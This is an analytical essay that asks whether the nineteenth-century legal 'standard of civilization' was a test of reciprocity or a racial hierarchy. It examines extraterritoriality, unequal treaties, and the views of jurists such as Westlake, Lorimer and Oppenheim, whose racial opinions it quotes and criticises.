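# Was the nineteenth-century standard of civilization a test of reciprocity or a racial hierarchy?

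## What the standard of civilization was

The standard of civilization was the set of conditions that European states and their lawyers laid down in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries for treating a non-European country as a full legal equal. A country that met the conditions could expect foreign governments to respect its laws and not interfere with its courts. Countries that fell short often had to accept foreign judges on their own soil and import duties they could not change, and many lost their independence.

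No treaty ever listed the conditions. Diplomats and textbook writers worked them out case by case. According to Barry Buzan's *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* (2014), their usual yardstick was whatever form of government prevailed in Europe at the time. (The English school is a tradition in the study of international relations that treats states as members of a society with common rules.)

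### The family of nations

Nineteenth-century lawyers used the term "family of nations" for the states that recognized one another as full subjects of international law. The Christian states of Western Europe were the original members, since the law had grown up among them through custom and treaty. *International Law. A Treatise* (Oppenheim, 1912), a leading English textbook, says the family went on to include each new Christian state in Europe, then Christian states overseas such as the United States, then the Ottoman Empire in 1856, and Japan by the end of the century.

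Outside the family of nations, a government had few legal protections. Earlier writers, such as the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, had derived the law of nations from natural law, the principles that reason or God's will gave to everyone, so in theory it bound all peoples alike. Lai (2014), in *Sovereignty and "Civilization"*, describes how positivism displaced this doctrine in the nineteenth century. Positivists held that international law consisted of what sovereign states had agreed to in treaties or made habitual in their dealings. Europeans had developed most of these treaties and customs among themselves, and on the positivist view the law did not cover a region until European legal practice had spread there.

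The legal scholar Antony Anghie writes in *Das Mass der Zivilisation*, an essay for the Berlin arts center HKW, that European lawyers also justified the standard by claiming that the peoples of Africa and most of Asia lacked the understanding and customs to follow Western norms on trade, property and war. Oppenheim wrote that members of the family of nations dealt with outsiders at their own discretion. He thought Christian morality ought to guide the members, but conceded that their practice was frequently "arbitrary and barbarous".

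A political community entered the family of nations when existing states recognized it, that is, accepted it as a state with rights and duties under international law. Recognition could be explicit, as in the 1856 peace treaty that admitted the Ottoman government to the "concert" of Europe, or tacit, when other governments began to treat a country as a member.

Recognition also came in degrees. Persia, Siam (now Thailand), China, Morocco and Abyssinia (now Ethiopia) had treaties with the European powers and exchanged diplomats with them. China, Persia and Siam also took part in the Hague Peace Conferences of 1899 and 1907 on the laws of war and the settlement of disputes. Oppenheim nevertheless counted all five as inside the family of nations for some purposes and outside it for others. He did not deny that they were civilized, but wrote that their civilization had not yet reached the point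 where their governments and people could carry out every rule of international law. The Scottish jurist James Lorimer had gone further in 1883 and divided humanity into three zones, with a grade of recognition for each. *A Conceptual History of Recognition in British International Legal Thought* argues that recognition in this period ranked political communities, and that the ranking made it easier for those at the top to exploit those at the bottom.

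### Foreign courts and unequal treaties

For a country in the middle of this ranking, the most visible consequence was extraterritoriality, which meant that foreigners answered to their own consuls or courts instead of local courts. A consul was an official whom a government posted to a foreign port to look after its merchants and sailors, so the arrangement is also called consular jurisdiction. In the Ottoman Empire it rested on the capitulations, which were grants and treaties that gave Europeans this and other privileges. In China it followed the first Opium War (1839–1842), in which Britain defeated the ruling Qing dynasty and gained five ports where its subjects could live and trade under the authority of British consuls.

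One of the five was Xiamen, which the British called Amoy. *A Legal Perspective on the Early Treaty Ports*, by the historian Peter Thilly, reconstructs a killing there in 1854 from the consulate's files. A sailor named William Smith met Broderick McRitchie and some men from a British ship, the Bittern, in a public house behind the British firms on the harbor, where they drank six or eight wine glasses of brandy each. On the way back to the boats they got into a brawl, and a local fortune teller was stabbed to death. The sailors later claimed that a group had followed them to rob them. A beggar who saw the fight said that it began with a quarrel over a boatman's fare, and in another account the men had tried to steal a fortune teller's lantern. A crowd chased Smith, caught him, and delivered him to the British consul "bound by the thumbs and arms".

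The dead man was Chinese and died in a Chinese city, but the case went to a British official. The file is more than a hundred pages long, and its title lists the Queen and a Chinese complainant, Hwang Wgo, against Smith, McRitchie and a third man, John Allen.

The consul had a few staff and no real police force, and he needed an employee to translate when Malay-speaking sailors gave evidence. Nobody had settled which parts of English law he should apply, or how. When a consul at Xiamen had some sailors whipped after a theft in late 1851, the governor of Hong Kong wrote back that he did not disapprove, but that consuls who did such things exposed themselves to legal proceedings.

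The British government supplied some of the missing rules through an Order in Council, a decree that the monarch issues on the advice of ministers. The Order, printed in the government's official journal, The Gazette, let a consul in China hear any civil suit between British subjects in his district. The losing side could appeal to the consul's superior, the Chief Superintendent of Trade, if the sum in dispute was a thousand dollars or less, and to the Supreme Court of Hong Kong if it was larger. Assessors sat with the consul but had no vote on the merits. If they disagreed with him, he had to record their dissent and its grounds in the minutes. The Order also let him enforce his judgment by seizing goods or by imprisonment.

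In 1865 Britain went further and opened a Supreme Court for China and Japan in Shanghai. The rules in the *Directory and Chronicle* for 1870 let a lower, "provincial" court impose up to twelve months in prison and a fine of up to a thousand dollars, and required it to reserve graver cases for the Supreme Court. This system was much more formal than the earlier one, in which a consul had to guess whether he could whip a thief, but the court was still foreign.

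Extraterritoriality was usually established by an unequal treaty, which a government typically signs under military pressure and which binds it to concessions the other side does not return. The standard example is the Treaty of Nanjing, which ended the first Opium War. The Australian lawyer Lyndel Prott (1987), in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, notes that Britain imposed it by threatening to bombard the city, and that it established extraterritoriality and fixed China's tariffs at a low rate. A Chinese merchant in London got no such privilege and remained under English law and English judges. Other treaties contained a one-sided most-favored-nation clause, which gave a foreign power any privilege the country later granted to another. These arrangements lacked reciprocity, in which each side owes the other the same treatment and is able to deliver it. Lai found that Western lawyers who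 examined China's treaties asked whether the negotiations had involved duress or false statements, but ignored the difference in military power behind them.

### Gong's five requirements

The fullest attempt to say what the standard demanded came long after it had lost its force. Gerrit Gong, a scholar of international relations, published *The Standard of "Civilization" in International Society* in 1984. By his account, as Prott sets it out in her review, the standard in its most developed form had five requirements:

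1. The state guarantees basic rights: life, dignity and property, and freedom of travel, commerce and religion. The rights of foreigners matter most here.
2. The state has an organized bureaucracy that runs the government with some efficiency, and it has some capacity to defend itself.
3. The state follows generally accepted international law, including the laws of war, and maintains courts, codes and published laws that give justice to foreigners and natives alike.
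4. The state keeps up adequate and permanent channels for diplomacy.
5. The state by and large conforms to the customs of "civilized" international society. Suttee (the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre), polygamy and slavery all counted against it.

Gong tied the standard partly to the practical problem of keeping Europeans and their property safe abroad. Most of the list fits that purpose, but the last item fits it less well, since a country where men take several wives may still pay its debts and protect foreign merchants.

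Gong also saw that the reasoning was circular. Europe's liberal norms defined civilization, so countries that did not follow them counted as uncivilized. China, Japan and Siam had their own historic standards of civilization, which they had to compromise or surrender to satisfy the European one.

Lawyers of the time gave no list of criteria as clear as Gong's, and some admitted that the standard was imprecise. Lai collects their admissions. In an 1895 textbook, Thomas J. Lawrence made a degree of civilization the first qualification for membership of the family of nations, but wrote that "it is difficult to define the exact amount" and that no general rule was possible. That same year, Thomas A. Walker defined international law as the law among civilized nations, but struggled to define "civilized". He called civilization "the condition, in brief, of a progressive society", then added that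 "the term is purely relative".

Lawrence's own examples show how little guidance this gave. He thought that an enlightened chief in the South Sea Islands who was eager to follow civilized usage would probably not persuade Europe and America to deal with him as they dealt with one another. But Turkey, China and Japan, in his account, had come under international law as soon as they asked to. Seventeen years later, Oppenheim still placed China partly outside it.

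The lawyers also disagreed on how a country became a member. Walker required "regular recognition" without defining it. William E. Hall thought that a country hardly needed an express act of accession. Lawrence thought the consent of the most important members, including Britain, was enough. Oppenheim set three conditions: the candidate had to be a civilized state in constant contact with the members, it had to consent to be bound by international law, and the existing members had to consent to receive it. Under the third condition, the members could keep out a country that was both civilized and willing to join.

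Lai concludes that Gong went too far, and that there was a discourse of civilization but no standard. In Lai's account, European diplomats settled each country's position in separate negotiations, according to their own interests and without applying a general rule. Lai seems right that there was no checklist, but the word "civilization" could still have set limits, since courts regularly apply terms as loose as "reasonable care". It is safest to read Gong's five requirements as a historian's summary of what European governments tended to demand.

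### From the 1840s to the years after 1945

The contrast between "civilized" and "barbarian" is old and found in many cultures. Its use as a European legal term dates from the nineteenth century, and in East Asia it followed the use of naval force. The Treaty of Nanjing was signed in 1842, and Commodore Matthew Perry led the American expedition to Japan in 1853 and 1854. Shahabuddin notes in *Standard of Civilisation in International Law* that the usual history of Japan's "semi-civilized" status begins with this expedition. The Ottoman Empire's admission followed in 1856. In 1884 and 1885 the European powers met in Berlin to settle terms for their expansion in Africa, and the idea that they held a trust there on behalf of "civilization" dates from about the same time. Japan defeated China in 1895, and the foreign courts in Japan closed in 1899.

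The language of civilization remained in use after the First World War. The 1920 statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the first standing world court, authorized its judges to apply general principles of law "recognized by civilized nations", and the statute of today's International Court of Justice still contains the phrase. The League of Nations placed some colonial territories under mandates, which let outside powers govern them in the name of a "sacred trust of civilization". According to E-International Relations, an online publisher of scholarship, the mandates and the United Nations trusteeships that succeeded them offered the prospect of eventual membership in international society, though most people at the time thought the colonies would need many decades, if not centuries, to qualify.

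The legal test had already begun to change. The Montevideo Convention, which American states signed in 1933, defined a state by its permanent population, territory, government and capacity to deal with other states, and left civilization out. In 1943 China ended the last consular jurisdiction imposed by the old treaties. After 1945 the right of self-determination opened membership of international society to nearly all peoples and, in Buzan's account, the standard collapsed. In 1947 the jurist Hersch Lauterpacht wrote that international law no longer distinguished between civilized and uncivilized states for the purpose of recognition.

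The functional reading is that the standard tested whether a state could keep treaties and protect foreigners, and that a state that passed could expect equal treatment. The racial reading is that the standard ranked peoples by race or culture and served to justify ruling them. Which reading better explains which countries Europe admitted, which it refused, and when it reversed those decisions?

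## The standard as a test of whether a state could keep its side of a bargain

On the functional reading, a government that signs a treaty needs a partner that can carry it out, and its merchants and sailors abroad need police and courts. A state that cannot meet these needs cannot return the treatment it would receive as an equal, so the members of the family of nations have a fair reason to withhold equal status until it can. On this view, "civilized" was a pompous word for a capacity that any country could acquire.

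Gong's version rests on two problems that Europeans faced as they spread across the world. One was the practical need to protect Europeans and their property abroad, to which he traced consular jurisdiction. The other, in a passage that Lai quotes, was the philosophical question of which countries deserved recognition. The standard gave lawyers a doctrine for limiting recognition to countries they regarded as civilized.

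These problems could be solved separately. A consular court protected a British merchant in Shanghai whether or not Britain counted China as a full member of the family of nations, and Britain could have recognized China as an equal and still bargained for the court. Gong's account therefore needs a link between protecting foreigners and granting recognition, which lawyers of the period provided with the idea of reciprocity.

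### Carrying out a treaty

To keep a treaty, a state needs certain domestic laws as well as good faith, as Oppenheim explained in *International Law. A Treatise*. International law, he argued, binds states and does not by itself bind the people inside them. A judge applies one of its rules only if the country has adopted the rule by statute or custom, and must follow domestic law if the two conflict. A state therefore needs laws that give foreign envoys their privileges, protect the life and liberty of foreign residents, and punish certain acts on its soil against other states. If its law refuses justice to foreigners whom its citizens have injured, the state breaks an international duty, and its judges alone cannot correct this.

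A ruler's promise is worth little unless somebody can turn it into law and somebody else will apply that law. This explains Oppenheim's first condition for admission to the Family of Nations, that the candidate be a civilized state. The civilization he had in mind need not be Christian, but it had to enable a government and its subjects to understand the principles of international law and act on them. He wrote that members could not apply those principles to a state unable to apply them in return, but could well apply them to one that was both able and willing. Abyssinia, though Christian, fell short by this measure.

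William Hall, whose textbook went through several editions, gave a related reason. He described international law as an artificial system produced by modern Europe, and thought that countries with a different civilization could not be supposed to understand it. Oppenheim asked whether a state could carry out its obligations, which a government in Beijing could show by its conduct. But Hall presumed that such a government did not know the rules, and left it to prove otherwise.

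Members of the family of nations, by contrast, were presumed to meet their international duties. Oppenheim told judges in a civilized state to assume, where the statutes were silent, that its law met those duties, because a member would not leave such a gap on purpose. He knew that members' laws sometimes conflicted with international law. His example of a court that had to apply national law anyway was British, the Moray Firth case, and nobody concluded from it that Britain was unfit for the family of nations. Other states treated a member's defective law as a breach that it ought to put right, but took an outsider's as a sign that the country was not ready.

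Debt is a good place to look for this difference, since a loan is a bargain. The Cambridge lawyer John Westlake (1914), in *The Collected Papers of John Westlake on Public International Law*, which reprints chapters he first published in 1894, asked when a government may step in for citizens who have lent money to a foreign state. He separated public loans from ordinary contracts. A contractor cheated by a foreign government can normally sue in that country, and his own government may intervene if the courts there refuse him justice. A state that cuts the interest on its bonds does so by legislation and says that it cannot pay more. Other governments usually left their bondholders to bear the loss, unless the state treated foreign creditors worse than its own. Westlake thought this was right because every legal system makes some allowance for honest debtors who cannot pay, and he saw no reason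 to deny it to states.

Hall disagreed. He saw no difference in principle between a loan and a contract, though he admitted that governments treated them differently. But their quarrel was over when to intervene, and neither man treated default as grounds for taking away a state's equal standing. So a state could fail to keep its side of a bargain and remain a full member.

### Treaties before the standard

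Europeans had also done business with Asian rulers for centuries before anyone asked whether those rulers were civilized. In 1535 Suleiman the Great granted capitulations to the king of France. *Henry Stanley's The East and The West* (Cobbing, 2015) describes them as gifts from sultans who were then all-powerful. Europeans later came to see the same privileges as their birthright. Montesquieu helped spread the belief that Eastern despots enslaved their subjects with barbarous laws, from which Europeans were entitled to be exempt. When Western governments made terms with China and Japan, they cited fears of tyranny and torture to justify similar privileges.

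Separate courts for foreigners are therefore older than the standard of civilization. The functional reading is right that they addressed a practical problem, because people who live under different laws need some way to settle disputes. But a sultan who granted this privilege was not admitting that his own courts were unfit. The practical problem already existed in 1535, so it does not explain why lawyers three centuries later took the arrangement as proof of inferiority.

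In Lai's summary, Charles Alexandrowicz, a historian of international law, argued in 1973 that once positivists abandoned natural law, international law "shrank into an Euro-centric system" that discriminated against other civilizations, while colonialism advanced in parallel.

Positivism could have had this effect because, if law consists of what states have agreed, somebody has to decide which states have agreed to it. The historian Harald Kleinschmidt describes a related difficulty for the jurist Bergbohm, who published a book on treaties as a source of law in 1877. A government could not hold outsiders to the new rules in a law-making treaty without military force, or at least diplomatic pressure. Bergbohm concluded that such treaties were formal declarations and not agreements in the legal sense. If so, even their European signatories had made no binding bargain, which weakens the case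 for excluding China for failing to keep one.

Gong rejected the link between positivism and the standard. He argued that the idea of civilization was centuries older than nineteenth-century positivism, and that the standard only added explicit legal concepts to it. He also doubted that the earlier universal family of nations Alexandrowicz described had ever existed outside "the conceptions of European theorists".

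His doubt about the past has force, because a law that covers all peoples can still favor those with the ships to enforce it. The historian Perry Anderson, in an essay also called *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, points out that Grotius gave kings the right to punish grave violations of natural law even when the offenders had done them no injury. Anderson takes this as a license to attack and conquer anyone who stood in the way of European expansion.

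French merchants in Ottoman ports relied on a grant from a real government, whatever European theorists believed about natural law. Europe was also not the only place with rules between states. E-International Relations' *Civilizations and Global Hierarchies* recounts the view of English school writers, including Bull and Watson, that the world contained several regional international societies when European expansion began. The same essay quotes the historian A.H.L. Heeren, who in 1834 described the European states as alike in manners, religion and social improvement and "cemented together by a reciprocity of interests". Many later lawyers also put likeness and reciprocity together, but the centuries of trade with the Ottomans suggest that reciprocity could exist between states that were not much alike.

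Gong's side can still reasonably answer that the nineteenth century changed what a host government had to do. Far more foreigners came, they stayed longer, and they brought banks, steamships and lawsuits. A ruler who could honor a trading privilege in 1600 might be unable to run the courts that a port full of foreigners needed in 1860. This seems partly right. It means the case for the functional reading depends mostly on the courts, since Asian governments had long shown that they could keep a treaty.

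### Courts for people far from home

Westlake wrote that people throughout Europe and America had similar families, occupations, laws and books, and that an educated traveler scarcely felt a stranger in another country's schools or law courts. Foreigners there mixed with the population and usually felt safe under local justice. In Turkey, Persia, China, Japan and Siam, he argued, Europeans lived as a class apart. Even if they had been sure that the local judges were honest, the courts lacked the machinery to protect "the unfamiliar interests arising out of a foreign civilisation". A judge who has never seen a marine insurance policy, for instance, may struggle to enforce one however fair he is.

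This argument is practical and does not insult the judges, but it applies in both directions. An English judge knew as little about Chinese family property or inheritance as a magistrate in Canton knew about marine insurance. If the only problem had been that judges on each side did not understand the other's law, both sides would have needed protection from each other's judges, but the treaties protected only one side.

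Westlake's own account of consular jurisdiction also weakens the claim that Asian states were poor treaty partners. Consuls had only small forces, so in the long run their jurisdiction depended on the local government's support under the treaties. He argued that no government could give that support unless it had a stable order of its own, organized force, and leaders who could appreciate the needs of a different legal order. For this reason he insisted that these countries were civilized, though their civilizations differed from Europe's.

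Westlake held that, among states that shared the European civilization, a foreigner had to accept the local courts as he found them. Institutions that the inhabitants thought good enough for themselves were normally good enough for visitors, and a visitor's government did not intervene as long as he was treated the same as natives. Haiti imprisoned an American named Van Bokkelen for debt. A Haitian could have gone free by signing over his property to his creditors, but Van Bokkelen was denied this because he was a foreigner. The United States intervened and obtained his release without needing a consular court.

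A government could also intervene if a court denied justice by refusing to hear a case, delaying it without good reason, or giving a manifestly unjust judgment. But the injustice had to be obvious to the general opinion of countries with European civilization. Westlake wrote that a trial without a jury, for example, was no ground for complaint, since many of those countries did without juries.

The American Civil War strained this rule. President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court examine his detention, for citizens and foreigners alike. In one case a military commander refused to obey a writ in favor of a prisoner named Rahming, and the Supreme Court issued an order against the commander. Hall thought that a government might have to leave its subjects to a harsh foreign law, but did not have to let a foreign state break its own law in its treatment of them.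 Westlake answered that the constitutional question did not concern Britain. Most European and American governments would have assumed similar powers in such an emergency, and Britain could ask only for equal treatment, no undue harshness and reasonable grounds for each arrest. Lord Russell, the foreign secretary, eventually acquiesced in the suspension as it affected British subjects.

The United States, a leading member of the family of nations, could thus lock up foreigners without a judge, against the view of its own highest court, and its partners would respond by arguing about individual prisoners. The functional reading can explain some of this leniency. Britain had good evidence of how American courts behaved in ordinary times and expected those times to return, whereas it had less experience of courts in Siam. But Britain obtained a standing exemption from the Siamese courts, which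 left little occasion to learn whether they had improved.

Westlake had another test for the countries that Europeans were then dividing among themselves, and it is the passage that fits the functional reading best. The heading of this part of the 1894 chapters calls government the international test of civilization. He set aside the mental and moral character of individuals, and also their domestic habits. When people of European race arrive among American or African tribes, he wrote, the first necessity is a government that can do three things:

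- let the newcomers carry on the complex life they were used to at home;
- keep European powers from fighting each other over the same land;
- protect the natives in a security and well-being at least equal to what they had before.

International law had to take account of such a government if the natives could supply it, and treated them as uncivilized if only Europeans could. The Asian empires met this test, and Westlake thought that Mexico and Peru before the Spanish conquest had also ranked as states.

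The test can be criticized for measuring the comfort of one side, although the welfare of the natives is one of its three purposes. It required that Europeans be able to live as they did at home, but only that natives be no worse off than before. Westlake also left the treatment of natives to the conscience of whichever state took the territory, because he thought international society was too weak to police rules made for outsiders. Such rules, he argued, would either lapse or become pretexts for selfish interests. He had a point about pretexts, but his position meant that a government that failed its native subjects broke no international rule, while one that failed European settlers would face complaints from other European powers.

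He also took the arrival of the settlers for granted. "The inflow of the white race cannot be stopped", he wrote, where there was land to farm, ore to mine, trade to develop or sport to enjoy. Anyone who wanted to keep white people out would need a government on the spot to do it, so in his view the conclusion was the same either way. But a community that had governed itself well enough for its own purposes could fail this test because of people it had never invited. What it lacked was the power to control them. Lack of power to resist is a poor measure of whether someone will keep a bargain. (Westlake's views on the treaties that African rulers signed belong with the Berlin Conference.)

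Oppenheim, who edited the 1914 volume after Westlake's death, remembered him as free from racial prejudice. The shift in Westlake's test from religion and manners to government was part of a wider change. According to *A Conceptual History of Recognition*, British thinking about recognition moved in the late colonial period from Christianity, civilization and progress toward technical questions of government and territory, and eventually arrived at an account that "normalised inferiority into difference". Institutional language could describe a real requirement while also making an old ranking sound neutral.

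Passing Westlake's test did not bring equality either. European states would make treaties with a country that passed, observe the laws of war toward it, and regard its territory as held by the same kind of title as their own, so that nobody could claim it simply by moving in. China had all of this and still had foreign courts. Westlake separated China from France because China lacked the shared civilization, which he described partly in terms of monogamous marriage and respect for women. On the functional reading, his test can explain why Europeans dealt with China as a state, but it does not explain why they denied China full equality.

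### Making a state wait

Hedley Bull, one of the founders of the English school, wrote the foreword to Gong's book in 1984, the same year he and Adam Watson published the essay collection *The Expansion of International Society*. Bull thought that if a government really could not protect foreigners or apply the law to others, keeping it out of international society for a time was justified. He argued that nobody could reasonably have expected European states to give the full benefits of membership to political communities that were in no position to reciprocate.

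The argument follows from a distinction in Bull's earlier book, *The Anarchical Society*, which Lai quotes. States form an international system as soon as they have enough contact to affect each other's decisions. They form an international society only when they see themselves as bound by common rules and share in the working of common institutions. So a state can trade and fight with its neighbors for centuries and still belong only to the system. Bull reasons that if the others treated such a state as a member of the society, they would have to observe rules toward it that it did not observe toward them.

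Much then depends on who decides that a people cannot reciprocate, and on what evidence. According to E-International Relations, Europeans did not think they had to observe the same restraints in colonial wars as in wars among themselves. They assumed that "savages" could not be expected to reciprocate, and so gave them no protection under the laws of war. A people attacked in this way had little opportunity to show that it would have kept the rules.

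Oppenheim's account of actual admissions also fits Bull's argument imperfectly. He wrote that full membership for Persia, Siam, China and the rest depended entirely on their own efforts, and gave Japan as the example. Yet he also wrote that "pressing circumstances" had recently compelled the Christian states to receive several non-Christian ones. If states were admitted for passing a test of capacity, pressing circumstances should not have been necessary. Oppenheim did not say what the circumstances were, though he dated Japan's place among the Great Powers from its war with China in 1895.

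Membership did not guarantee reciprocity in politics. Westlake recounts that when smaller powers that had moved troops or spent money on the Waterloo campaign wanted a say in the peace of 1815, the four great allies against Napoleon would tell them nothing until the four had agreed among themselves. In 1878 the Congress of Berlin forced Romania to exchange territory under a treaty it had not signed. Westlake did not condemn this, since he thought it might be a step toward a European government. Full members received narrower benefits, chiefly the right to judge foreigners in their own courts and the presumption that those courts were adequate. These were the benefits Bull thought Europeans could fairly withhold.

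The years after 1945 offer a rough check on his argument, because states then entered international society without having to meet the old standard. Bull and Watson wrote in their conclusion, which Prott quotes in *The Standard of 'Civilization'*, that much of the world lived under "states that are not states in the strict sense, but only by courtesy". If reciprocity had to come before membership, admitting such states should have seriously damaged the rules. Bull and Watson did see disarray, but they did not blame it solely, or perhaps even mainly, on the new Asian and African states. They pointed to the ideological divisions that followed the Russian Revolution, the two world wars, rapid technological and social change, and nuclear weapons. The comparison is loose, since the powers that admitted these states had more means of influencing them than a consul had in 1850 and less need to station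 judges among them. Still, on Bull and Watson's account, international society admitted members that could not do everything expected of a state, and its disarray perhaps came mainly from other causes.

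## The standard as racial hierarchy and as pretext

Critics of the functional reading make three claims that people often confuse. The first is that the criteria for full membership were racial, so a people's descent counted for or against it whatever its government did. The second is that the criteria were a pretext for governments that wanted trade, land or control. The third is that there were no criteria, only the word "civilized", which diplomats attached to decisions they had made on other grounds.

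Evidence for one of these claims can count against another. A jurist who sincerely believed that Turks were an inferior race was not using race as a pretext. If diplomats applied no criteria, they cannot have applied racial ones, although the vocabulary could still have been racial. Textbooks can show whether jurists ranked people by descent, but showing that a government's stated reason was not its real one requires more than textbooks.

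### James Lorimer's three zones

James Lorimer divided humanity into three zones in *The Institutes of the Law of Nations* (1883). He held that civilized peoples had a right to full political recognition, barbarous peoples to partial recognition, and savages to "natural or mere human recognition". He put Turkey, Persia, the states of Central Asia, China, Siam and Japan in the second zone and most of the remaining non-European world in the third.

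Lorimer, professor of public law at Edinburgh, accepted that the zones might come either from race or from different stages of development within one race. But he drew the border of the first zone by descent. It included the states of Europe, the American states that had broken away from them, and Europe's colonies "in so far as these are peopled by persons of European birth or descent". That wording put a settler in Canada inside the first zone and a Cree hunter in the same colony outside it, though both lived under the same government and courts. A border that divides the subjects of a single state is hard to explain on the functional reading.

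A few pages later, Lorimer gave a test that a defender of the functional reading could adopt almost unchanged. To be entitled to recognition, he wrote, a state must have the will and the power to reciprocate the recognition it demands. It had the power if it could consent, make contracts and carry out its decisions. Others had to presume that it had the will unless something disproved it, because Lorimer held that the golden rule was common to all humanity. A state that met both conditions had a right to recognition, and he criticized writers who treated recognition as a courtesy because that left it to "mere human caprice".

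He then argued that a state's creed could disprove its will to reciprocate. Britain gave citizenship to Muslims, Jews, atheists and communists without asking what they believed, because the state could compel them to obey the law if they acted on a creed that denied other people's rights. No authority could compel a state, so if a state professed such a creed, its neighbors had to assume it would act on it.

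This is a serious argument, and Lorimer did not aim it only at Asia. He wrote that in 1793 the French Convention ordered its generals to spread the Revolution by force, that almost every European state then withdrew its ambassador from Paris, and that France regained its place only when it restored a limited monarchy. He thought Russia would lose recognition if the Nihilists, a revolutionary movement, took power there, and he considered Ireland unsafe to recognize because of its ties to Rome.

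Lorimer was also more open to China than his zones suggest. Religions failed his test if they claimed to be the only channel of God's law, since their followers could not accept anyone else's law as valid. Chinese ethics made no such claim, and Lorimer quoted a colleague, Robert Flint, who thought that almost every moral precept in the Christian scriptures had a counterpart in the Chinese classics. Lai takes Lorimer to mean that non-Christian races had to assimilate Christianity before they could understand the human nature they shared with Europeans. But the passage Lai cites is about the exclusive religions, by which Lorimer meant chiefly Islam and Judaism.

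When Lorimer reached those religions, he stopped treating the test as something a state could pass. France had returned by changing its government. The Ottoman government had announced reforms in 1856 and 1876, but Lorimer wrote that even if these had been honest and had taken effect, Turkey's international character would not have improved, because the Koran would still have stood in the way. He called it nonsense to speak of the recognition of Muslim states as "a question of time". He did not weigh what the Ottomans had done for foreigners since the capitulations of 1535, although three centuries of dealings ought to count for something in a test of willingness to reciprocate.

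Lorimer also denied that giving up the creed would remove the obstacle. He wrote that among the peoples he called Semitic, conversion to Christianity generally left an individual's case unaltered. His main example was Benjamin Disraeli, Lord Beaconsfield, who came from a Jewish family, had joined the Church of England as a boy and had twice been prime minister. Lorimer disliked Disraeli's foreign policy, called it contrary to the idea of reciprocity, and traced it to his race. His only evidence was Disraeli's novels and speeches. Lorimer also thought the Turks "as a race" were probably incapable of the development that constitutional government required. In these passages he attributed the supposed lack of will to descent, so his argument is not functional, even though he used the word "reciprocity".

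Lorimer's belief in race did not always lead him to exclude people. He had read the ethnologists of his day, and he asked whether Europeans were right to judge a nation of another race by how closely it approached their own idea of a state. He compared this to explaining Chinese by the grammar of the Romance and Germanic languages. He thought Britain would probably not turn India into a copy of itself, and he hoped that some still unknown Asian form of political organization might develop there. He also did not think European states were equal to one another, and he called it a farce to recognize Montenegro as the equal of Austria or Russia, as if one Montenegrin could hold his own against 150 Austrians.

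Lorimer's work is good evidence for the claim about race, at least in his own thinking, but poor evidence that he used the standard as a pretext. He stated his racial opinions openly and at length, and he criticized governments that misused recognition. He wrote that because no authority stood above the states, each one decided both the facts about a candidate and the law to apply, and could therefore "twist both facts and law to the gratification of its passions or its prejudices". He wanted jurists to limit this abuse by fixing scientific conditions for statehood, though he admitted that they could not eliminate it without an international legislature.

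It is uncertain how far Lorimer spoke for other lawyers. Gerry Simpson (2016), in *James Lorimer and the Character of Sovereigns*, doubts that his ideas were widely influential and notes that later scholars rarely cite him. But Simpson thinks Lorimer's habit of diagnosing states lasted longer. Lorimer took the terms "nonage", meaning legal childhood, and "imbecility" from the law of persons and applied them to political communities, and Simpson sees a similar way of thinking in later talk of "underdeveloped" and "failed" states. Lorimer moved in the same circle as Westlake and thanked him for suggestions and help with the proofs, but Westlake's own test was based on government, not creed.

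### Empire and the making of sovereignty

Antony Anghie argues in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) that colonial rule shaped sovereignty itself, whereas the usual account holds that Europeans worked out the rules of sovereignty among themselves and later extended them to everyone else. This is a broader claim than that some jurists held racist opinions. As Lai reports the argument, the line between civilized and uncivilized states was a "central feature" of nineteenth-century positivism, positivism was necessarily connected with the colonial encounter, and the mechanism of civilization was deliberately intended to deprive the non-Western world of equal rights.

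The degrees of recognition support Anghie's account of how the doctrine worked. China had enough legal standing to sign a binding treaty, but under that treaty it could not try a British sailor for killing a man in Xiamen. A government with no standing could not have given Britain a valid concession, and one with full standing would have been harder to refuse when it asked for the concession back. Partial recognition let the stronger side obtain valid concessions and keep them more easily. A doctrine like this could hardly have grown out of relations among European states alone, since they had accepted one another's courts.

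The claim about purpose is weaker. Lai objects that Anghie equates consequences with motives, and the objection is logically sound. The people who made a rule that favors the strong may have wanted that result, or they may have believed the rule was fair because they never felt its harm. Determining which is true requires evidence about those people.

In *The Gentle Civilizer of Nations*, the legal historian Martti Koskenniemi (2002) studied the international lawyers who founded the Institut de droit international in 1873 and their successors. He describes them as liberal reformers who favored free trade and human rights and spent much of their effort arguing against the selfish policies of states. Yet until 1914 they supported extending Western sovereignty beyond Europe, which they saw as the only organized way to bring civilization there. Koskenniemi thinks the results in the colonies were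 the opposite of what they had expected. If so, most of them were sincere, and "pretext" does not describe their beliefs, though it may describe how governments used them.

Anghie's link to positivism also needs qualification. Koskenniemi hopes to dispel the image of these lawyers as positivists enthusiastic about sovereignty. Lorimer, whose ranking by descent was explicit, defined the law of nations as "the law of nature realised in the relations of separate nations". According to the Institut de Droit International's *James Lorimer* (2017), the positivism that prevailed in Britain was alien to his subject, the philosophy of law. Natural law, which in theory covered all peoples, could therefore also support a racial hierarchy.

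*'Our passion for legality' (2008)* examines two British jurists who were involved in imperial politics. Travers Twiss helped create the Congo Free State, the African territory that King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his own, and Westlake supported the South African War. A lawyer who works for a colonial venture has an interest in his conclusions, so Twiss is more likely than Lorimer to have used the standard as a pretext. Westlake's support for the war is weaker evidence about race, because Britain fought it against two republics of European settlers.

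None of this defeats Anghie's main claim, because colonial rule could have shaped sovereignty whatever the jurists intended. The evidence does not establish that anyone planned this, and the claim is stronger if it does not depend on a plan.

### Older arguments for conquest

Perry Anderson puts the origin of the hierarchy much earlier. His 2023 essay in New Left Review begins with the Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria, who asked in the 1530s by what right Spain had taken possession of most of the Americas. Vitoria rejected three common answers: that the lands were empty, that the Pope had granted them to Spain, and that Christians had a duty to convert pagans by force. He instead based Spain's right on a universal "right of communication", which included freedom to travel, trade and preach. If the inhabitants resisted, the Spaniards could defend themselves, build forts, seize land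 and eventually enslave those who kept resisting.

On paper this right was reciprocal. An Aztec merchant was as free to land in Seville as a Spanish merchant was to land in Mexico, but only the Spanish had ships that could make the crossing. A rule can treat both sides alike and still benefit only one, so showing that a rule was the same for everyone is not enough to support the functional reading.

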